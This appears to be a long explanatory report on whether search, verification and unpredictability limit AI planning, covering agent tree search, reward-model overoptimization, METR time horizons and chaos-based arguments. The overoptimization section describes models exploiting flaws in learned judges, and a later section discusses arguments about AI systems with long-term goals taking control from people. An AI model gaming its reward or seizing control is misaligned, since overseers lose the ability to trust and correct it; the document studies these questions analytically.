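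A test on simulated household tasks weakens the claim that an agent needs explicit search. An agent succeeded 77.8% of the time with FLARE and 61.3% without it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but ran no tree search, reached 77.4%. Training seems to have provided nearly the same benefit as searching while acting, much as it replaced search in Hex.

### Sharing results between branches

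Search takes a lot of computation for agents because each simulated future requires many calls to a language model. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by reusing results from other branches. Suppose an agent is planning a trip. Ordinary tree search treats choosing a flight and then a hotel as a different branch from choosing the same hotel and then the same flight. HyperMCTS records the average result for the combination, whatever the order. When the agent considers a decision, the program adds a bonus based on the results of earlier combinations that included it.

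The tests involved shopping lists and travel plans with many constraints, where one mistake can make the whole plan fail. One itinerary received 93.8% of the partial credit but failed because it scheduled the same attraction twice. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, HyperMCTS raised the share of fully correct plans from 28.6% without search to 47.3%, compared with 38.2% for the same tree search without shared results. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 27.6% to 41.5%.

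Xiao and colleagues also measured the cost of the shopping tasks with the Qwen model. RAP and LATS are earlier methods that use Monte Carlo tree search.

| Method | Fully correct | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| LATS | 53.3% | about 320,000 |
| FLARE | 53.3% | about 280,000 |
| RAP | 57.5% | 141,000 |
| HyperMCTS | 60.8% | 85,000 |

Without search, the model solved 46.7% of tasks. HyperMCTS solved 14 percentage points more but needed about 122 model calls per task. Increasing the number of options at each branching point from three to six improved no method by more than one point.

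More elaborate search did not always help. With FLARE, the older Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.7% of shopping tasks, compared with 49.2% without search. Averaged over shopping and travel, FLARE also did worse than Reflexion, a simpler method in which the model revises its answer after feedback.

HyperMCTS learns its values from scratch for each task and needs a verifier to score each finished plan. The agent must also be able to undo its actions or try them in a simulator. It can remove an item from a shopping basket, for example, but it can't take back an email it has sent. A trained critic could score unfinished plans without completing them. PPO-MCTS, which Xiao and colleagues cite as an earlier use of tree search, uses a value network in this way to guide the search while a language model writes.

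### Do reasoning models already estimate value?

When a reasoning model abandons one approach for another, as DeepSeek's models did on Harth's card puzzle, it seems to be judging how likely the first approach is to work. FLARE offers further evidence that language models can assess possible futures. Its agents made better choices when a language model compared simulated sequences of steps than when they took the step that looked best. But comparing two written-out plans is easier than estimating, halfway through a task, how likely it is to succeed.

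Bai's experiment tests for such an estimate more directly, since its critic started as a copy of the policy. If the model already had an accurate value estimate that was easy to read out, ten rounds of training might have been enough to find it, but the critic began far worse than a constant guess. On the tool-use tasks, it explained about 10% of the variation in its training targets after 50 steps and about 40% after 200, even though its attention layers stayed fixed, so the original network may contain much of the necessary information. But Bai and colleagues also trained other layers, which could have learned to estimate value from scratch. A clearer test would freeze the whole network and train only a small program to read the value from its internal numbers, as Jenner and colleagues did for future chess moves.

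The evidence so far suggests that language models can usefully judge their own progress, but not that they have reliable value estimates for long tasks. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models' poorer judgment and limited ability to check themselves still hold back research and engineering, even when they write far more code than a person. He also expects each new model to catch up with people in some of the areas where people are still ahead.

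## Tasks where no program can check the result

AlphaGo Zero and the coding agents at Z.ai learned to evaluate unfinished work by training on final results, which the rules of Go and test programs made easy to obtain. But a value function predicts reward, so it can only be as good as the reward it learns from. If the reward is wrong, training produces accurate predictions of the wrong thing, as with the player in the counter game whose referee allows 16.

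This is the strongest form of the premise about external scoring. Someone who holds it can accept that a system learns to score intermediate steps and still ask how it would easily get a reliable final score in law, management or most of science.

### From proof checkers to outcomes years away

How hard a result is to check is a matter of degree. The times in this table are rough.

| How people check the result | Example | Time for one check | How a bad result can pass |
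|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal proof of a theorem | Seconds to hours | The formal statement differs from the question people meant |
| Test suite | Bug fix | Minutes | The tests miss a case |
| Expert opinion | Legal memo, research proposal | Hours or days | The experts share a blind spot or like confident writing |
| Outcome years later | New drug, new law | Years | Luck or some other cause produced the outcome |

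A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A test suite is weaker because it only samples the program's behaviour. If a test suite checks sorting on 20 lists, a program that merely stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass. People care about the outcome years later, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If good decisions work out 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, one success raises the probability that a decision was good only from 50% to 60%.

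A project often needs several kinds of check. Tests can show that each part of an app works, but only months of use will show whether anybody wants it. So the premise that most real tasks have no scorer often holds for a whole project but not for many of its parts.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Recent results from OpenAI show how well AI can handle long chains of reasoning when a checker exists. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign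 error, a kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of the field in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

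On these figures, fewer than one problem in ten led to a posted result. That success rate is not a serious problem when a program can check the results, because failed attempts use only computation. Without such a program, mathematicians would have to read thousands of plausible arguments to find the correct ones.

Research includes choosing which questions to work on, and no program checks that choice. Lean, for example, does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians had decided decades earlier that the local smoothing conjecture mattered.

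### Kambhampati's case for external verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a position paper from 2024, he and his colleagues treat a language model as a good source of guesses that cannot reliably check them. They propose a loop:

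1. The language model suggests a plan.
2. Outside programs check it, for example by testing whether each action is possible at the point where the plan calls for it.
3. The system turns any errors into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan.
4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the budget runs out.

Any guarantee that the plan works comes from the checkers. Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4's criticism of its own answers was unreliable, but that its answers improved with feedback from an exact checker.

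Reasoning models soon weakened part of this case. GPT-4 had solved about a third of the group's standard block-stacking puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, which the group tested in September 2024, solved 97.8% of them without an outside checker. But it solved only 52.8% when misleading words replaced the names of the actions, and it solved only about a quarter of larger puzzles that took at least 20 moves.

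The local smoothing proof is stronger evidence. OpenAI's models found it on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later, which suggests that Lean confirmed the proof but did not guide the search. The DeepMind model that wrote out its own search trees in chess also chose moves without an engine to check them, although it was trained on scores from engines.

A model doesn't always need an external verifier while it plans. It may still need one during training, and Kambhampati has since described the training of reasoning models as compiling a verifier's signal into the model. That version of his view fits the current results well. His practical advice also holds up, because a verifier still helps when one is available. For example, HyperMCTS, a travel and shopping planner, relied on one to score finished plans.

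### Patel's condition: cheap repetition in bulk

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2026 that a training task must have a clear result and also be cheap to repeat in bulk.

Launching a product has a fairly clear result, since the company can count its sales. But if an early decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 1,600 attempts to see the difference clearly, just as it does for the coding agent's choice of which file to open first. A company that launches four products a year would need 400 years to make that many attempts, while a coding agent can make them in parallel, each from an identical copy of the files.

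Tasks that no program can score can be difficult for two different reasons. A better judge would help with legal memos, where it is hard to tell good work from bad. It would help much less with product launches, where the difficulty is getting enough attempts.

Developers have some ways around the shortage. A simulator lets a system make many more attempts, but its errors become errors in the reward. Records of past launches supply many results at once, but a system that learns only from records can't try an option to find out whether it has overrated it. A system may also need less practice if it already knows a lot, as people do when they start a new job. Patel's point is therefore a serious objection to training directly on such tasks, but a weaker one to learning the relevant skills elsewhere.

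### Learned judges, rubrics and transfer

When no program can check the result, developers can train a network to predict what people would think of it. Such a *reward model* supplies the final score, unlike a critic, which predicts a score that comes from elsewhere. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
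2. A network learns to give every answer a number r, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number.
3. The number becomes the reward. Developers train the language model to earn more of it, or have the model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

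```
1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))
```

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A lead of 1 means people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of narrower questions. For a legal memo, the list might give three points for naming the right statute, two for the filing deadline and three for citing no overturned case. A second language model scores the memo against the list. Each question is easier to answer than "Is this a good memo?", and an expert writes the list only once per task. Partial credit also helps training when complete success is rare, as it did for the web-search agent. But a memo can earn all eight points and still give bad advice if the list omits the decisive consideration.

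Developers can also train on mathematics and code and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that no program can check. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and dropping a failed approach are useful in a legal argument as well as in a proof. This training needs no judge, but somebody still has to judge the other work to find out whether the skill carried over. It may not, as happened with the chess network that trained only on puzzles and got worse at whole games.

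### Optimising against an imperfect judge

A reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained to score highly on it will find some of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the true quality of the answers. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and recorded the gold score.

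The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

```
R = d · (α − β·d)
```

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the judge. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

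| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing among 22,000 answers is no better than choosing among six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d · (α − β·ln d), so R also rises and then falls as d increases.

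For true quality to fall as the judge's score rises, some kinds of answer must get high scores because of flaws the judge misses. Optimisation can then lead the model towards answers unlike any in the judge's training data. Random errors in the judge don't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both following a bell curve. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points above average in true quality, and one that scores 8 points above is expected to be 4 points above. The scores overstate the differences, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

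The language model could reach a higher gold score when the reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more, since its gold score peaked after about the same amount of optimisation. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier.

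Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true quality. Such training tends to exploit the length of answers, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

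Collecting more human judgments is the obvious remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much that can help. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the original model is at most

```
σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )
```

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If there are few comparisons, optimising harder doesn't raise the bound and may lower true quality. With p = 1 and plenty of optimisation, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as many judgments thus raise the limit by 38%.

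Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish fast.

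This result comes closer than any other on learned judges to the ceiling that the premise implies. But the bound keeps rising with M, and much of the slowness isn't due to the judge. Exceptional answers are rare under a bell curve, so even a perfect judge picking the best of 8,192 answers gains at most 4.2 standard deviations. The proof also assumes that knowing one answer's quality doesn't help predict another's, and that nobody uses early judgments to decide what to compare next. A developer can instead train the model, collect new comparisons of its improved answers and repeat. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests on real human preferences.

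### METR's judgment tasks

Most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. METR's original measure of how long a task AI can complete used tasks like these. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added tasks that require judgment.

In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential trend did continue on tasks with checkable answers.

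Designing an evaluation is a good example of a task where no program can check the result. A program can confirm that the evaluation runs, but not that it measures something important or that a high score will still be informative once developers start training for it. The designer has to foresee such problems.

The models were improving at this task too. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero throughout and missed this progress. But the grades are a few people's opinions, and there are few tasks of this kind. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the small number of tasks makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that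 such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) found the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

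These results support the claim that AI does worse on tasks that need judgment than on tasks a program can check, but they don't show that the lack of a checker is the cause. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and vaguer, and to depend more on knowledge of a particular organisation. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would need to compare pairs of tasks that are alike in these respects, but where a program can check only one of the two.

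### Todd's reply: worse is not the same as stuck

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that AI is still improving at tasks that are harder to check, though he estimates that it is a couple of years behind on them. He often hears that AI improves only at verifiable tasks, and says this confuses being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks the standard training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills carry over from checkable tasks. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

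Todd's best evidence comes from LMCA, a Redwood Research benchmark of over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument. Todd reports that models have improved steadily over three years and calculates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

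In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. People's ratings of the best models' creative writing have risen steadily, and readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Outside benchmarks, spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated bring in about 10% of book revenue.

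This evidence shows that AI is improving on some tasks where no program can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about the hardest cases, because every benchmark needs a way to assign scores. The research-taste benchmark, for example, measures how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance, which a computer can check. Such a test could not measure how well a model chooses which question a laboratory should spend five years on.

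Developers train models on human preferences, so a high rating from readers may partly reflect the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Readers of a short passage also can't tell whether the model could sustain a novel. Sales and spending are even less direct measures of quality, since they also depend on price and marketing.

LMCA avoids most of these problems, but a model that matched the experts perfectly would only have shown that it can judge arguments as well as they do, not that it can come up with good ones. The score also can't show whether a model is better than the experts, because any disagreement with them lowers it.

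Progress may also be continuing more slowly on tasks whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on harder-to-verify tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Messy instructions and unfamiliar code could account for much of that gap, so it doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that benchmark gains mean equal gains at work.

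Transfer matters most to Todd's case because it would let models improve at tasks that nobody can score or repeat in bulk. Rising scores in law or philosophy don't prove that transfer happens, since developers may also have trained models on expert ratings in those fields. Researchers could test for it directly by further training a copy of a model only on mathematics and code, then having experts compare legal or strategic advice from the original and the copy without knowing which wrote which.

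## Limits set by an unpredictable world

A planner with unlimited computation and an infallible judge of finished work can still fail because of events nobody could have foreseen. Some people therefore expect performance at long-range planning to level off, however able the planner is.

### Barak and Edelman: falling returns to foresight

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in 2022, in reply to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own would take control from people. It has five steps:

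1. To choose well, a planner has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. The further ahead those consequences lie, the more uncertain they are. Up to a point, a forecaster with more data and better models still does better than others.
3. Many real systems become unpredictable beyond some distance. The best forecast is then a simple rule, such as the historical average, which a moderately able forecaster can use as well as a brilliant one.
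4. Extra ability therefore pays off most on tasks with a short horizon and a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.
5. An AI engineer may far outperform a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems may learn to make long-term plans, but doubt that these plans would be much better than those made by people with AI tools.

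As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives, mayors and members of parliament had lower average scores than doctors, lawyers and economists, although leaders make decisions about a more distant future. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a discussion page from a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests another explanation. If leaders are also selected for charisma, their average test score will be lower, even if intelligence helps every one of them. The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence, and the argument depends mainly on how quickly events become unpredictable as one looks further ahead.

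### How errors grow in a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even when chance plays no part. An initial error δ grows to about δ·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for about

```
T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)
```

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that the forecast horizon T depends mostly on the error growth rate λ and only very weakly on the precision of the measurement. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and measuring a hundred times more precisely extends the forecast by ln 100 / λ, or about 6.6 days.

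| Improvement in measurement | Extra days if errors double daily | Extra days if errors double every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 5 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 17 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 100 |

In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to the short essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. To predict the position to within a centimetre after 12 hits, a player would have to know the starting position to within 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

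The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in turbulent fluids small errors grow faster. *Predictability in the large* finds a growth rate proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the size of the error, so an error half as large grows four times as fast. Suppose the last doubling before a forecast becomes useless takes four days. The doubling before it takes one day, the one before that six hours, and so on. However many doublings come first, the total stays below five days and eight hours. As long as this law holds, better measurement can't extend the forecast past that point.

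Meteorologists have long believed that the weather is inherently unpredictable beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute this. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

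Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so their results don't mean that anyone can forecast the weather a month ahead. Some of their adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to another model, the error fell by at most 21%. GraphCast's coarse grid also leaves out the small-scale motions that are thought to cause the two-week limit. The experiment still shows that the limit is less certain than it seemed, even for a system that scientists have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable estimate for companies or countries.

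### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A typical chaotic system stays within fixed bounds and eventually loses all information about where it started. The weather is roughly like this, since next year's temperatures will fall within a familiar range. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and are still far from any physical bound. A planner can therefore aim to accumulate resources or develop a technology without predicting daily events. Kosoy added that slow and fast processes run side by side, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

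Barak answered that such a system combines a slow trend, which a fairly simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, with a chaotic remainder that is just noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are usually more sensitive to noise. For example, suppose a forecast depends on whether an even number of 20 switches are on, and each switch is misread 5% of the time. The forecast is right only 56% of the time, whereas one that depends on a single switch is right 95% of the time.

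Kosoy found this argument unconvincing without a more rigorous statement. Barak's point about noise seems right for plans that need many uncertain things to go exactly as expected, but it doesn't mean that everyone already knows the best simple rules. As AI Impacts notes, it is difficult to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them.

### How close people are to the limit

The essay on chaos and superintelligence objects that if chaos made planning useless, it would also have prevented people from achieving anything. The argument from chaos holds only if people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist, and according to the essay, there is no good reason to believe they have.

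AI Impacts compares three games. Most people learn as children to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine can't do better. In chess, the best machines turned out to be far better than people. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces. A limit in one task therefore doesn't show how close people are to the limit in another.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human expertise. People develop reliable judgment where stable cues indicate what will happen and they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often have neither. Skill can still help in very uncertain fields such as poker and war, where good decisions reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing a win. Fields can also become more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork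 until meteorologists developed the theory behind it.

Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting political and economic events. The top participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. If political forecasts followed the formula above, tripling their range would require cubing the precision, for example from one part in a hundred to one in a million. The superforecasters can't have known the world that much better. Some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, and Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. The other participants' forecasts must therefore have been much less accurate than the available information allowed.

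This comparison doesn't show how much better than a superforecaster anyone could be. Sotala also cites a finding that the accuracy of forecasts of political events falls close to chance three to five years ahead. He concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on people, partly because it could track more causes at once than the three or so that people's mental simulations usually involve.

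### When a small lead is enough

Another commenter pointed out that a planner in a contest only has to predict further ahead than its opponent. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead may choose a better day to attack. In finance, a slightly better forecast of prices can earn a very large profit.

A small advantage matters more when the planner can use it often. Someone who wins 51% of independent even bets comes out ahead about 98% of the time after 10,000 bets, but only about 52% of the time after nine. A trading firm can make thousands of bets in a day, while a government may make only a few decisions about war in a generation. A small advantage is therefore more valuable in markets than in grand strategy, although a single advantage can still be decisive if the stakes are high enough.

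### Acting, observing and correcting

Barak and Edelman's argument starts from the need to predict, but a planner that can keep correcting its course needs much less foresight. Suppose an error doubles every day. After ten days without correction, the error is about a thousand times its original size. If the planner measures the error and corrects it back to its original size every day, the error never grows to more than twice that size.

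Good pinball players rarely have to predict a long series of bounces, because they catch the ball on a flipper, where it is easy to control, and aim for ramps that bring it back. Similarly, engineers can keep a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by vibrating it rapidly.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, calculated how much foresight such a planner needs. Their controller steers a system that outside disturbances keep pushing off course, and it knows the next k disturbances exactly. At every step it makes the best plan for the next k steps, carries out the first action and plans again. They compared its total cost with that of a planner that knows every disturbance in advance, and proved that the benefit of each extra step of foresight shrinks exponentially. For a task of T steps, foresight proportional to log T keeps the difference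 in total cost below a fixed amount. If each extra step of foresight halved that difference, about 10 steps would be enough for a task of 1,000 steps, and about 20 for a task of a million.

The proof assumes exact short-range predictions, a known system that responds in proportion to each push, and the ability to steer that system back after a disturbance. Many important decisions don't allow that kind of correction. A company can't easily move a factory, for example. When a choice can't be reversed, the planner still depends on a long-range forecast.

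The coin version of the counter game, in which a toss sets the limit at 15 or 12, shows how much a late observation can be worth.

| When the player sees the coin | Best plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| After the last move | 2, 4, 8, 11 | 11 |
| Before the last move | 2, 4, 7, then 14 or 10 | 12 |
| Before the first move | 14 or 11, depending on the coin | 12.5 |

A player who sees the coin's result just before the last move recovers two-thirds of what they lose by not knowing it from the start. The player only has to reach a position that leaves a good move for either result, and doesn't have to predict anything.

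Barak and Edelman could accept much of this, because quick correction is a short-range skill, and a human leader with AI tools could use it too. Kosoy doubted that people could easily direct such tools, because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. Barak replied that hacking, one of the tasks in dispute, is fairly well defined, since experts can check whether a security flaw is real. Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example but asked how anyone would verify that a defence against biological attack is foolproof.

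Barak also suggested a way to make the disagreement more precise. Researchers could list short-term measures that tend to go with long-term success, and call a strategy purely long-term if it can't be explained as progress on any combination of them. If AI-run companies regularly won with such strategies, Barak and Edelman would be wrong.

### What a learned value function can add

Unpredictability limits how well any planner, human or machine, can do with the information it has. Nobody knows how high this ceiling is for most real tasks, or how far below it people are. The ceiling would stop AI near the human level only on tasks where people are already close to it.

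A value function can help a planner approach this ceiling because it estimates the average future reward without having to predict each event. If the player sees the coin toss before the last move, a counter at 7 with one move left is worth 12, and a counter at 8 is worth 11. If the toss comes after the last move, a counter at 7 is worth only 10, while one at 8 is still worth 11. A program could learn these values from repeated play without predicting any toss, and so learn when to keep its options open. TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon this way, even though dice rolls are unpredictable.

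But a value function can't supply missing information. It can't recover the last half point in the coin game, which requires knowing the result before the first move. It also needs many comparable results to average, which ten-year projects rarely provide. And if a war or an invention changes how the world works, averages from before the change may be badly wrong.

Some knowledge remains useful after an unpredictable event. Sotala notes that superforecasters have shown no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could answer questions about what would follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

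## How long a task AI agents can now complete

The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up, according to METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure. If limits on search, learning, checking or prediction were already holding AI back, this growth should be slowing. But the measurements are least certain for the newest models, and data from inside AI companies give much lower figures.

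### From human timings to a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores the results with a program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the code might need much less time.

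An agent then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. The probability of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so its β is about 1. On this curve, the model succeeds on about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

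The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from 50%. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

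### From minutes to a working week

METR's series starts with GPT-2 (2019). The table gives the 50% horizons of some later models, with 95% confidence intervals. All rows but the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
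| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and among those released since 2024, every 89 days. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

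METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks. Faisal summarises a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks about a working week long, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

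That is a doubling time of about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January. None of the figures shows levelling off, and this difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the choice of tasks can easily change the result by that much. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed.

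### How far off the figures could be

METR has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models well. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 took an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate would fall to half, so the estimate of that point depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

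In March 2026, a researcher at METR calculated how much different choices in the analysis would change the results. The results for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the task range, were the most sensitive to these choices.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every failure on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success | 9 hours |
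| Correction for errors in the task lengths | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours |

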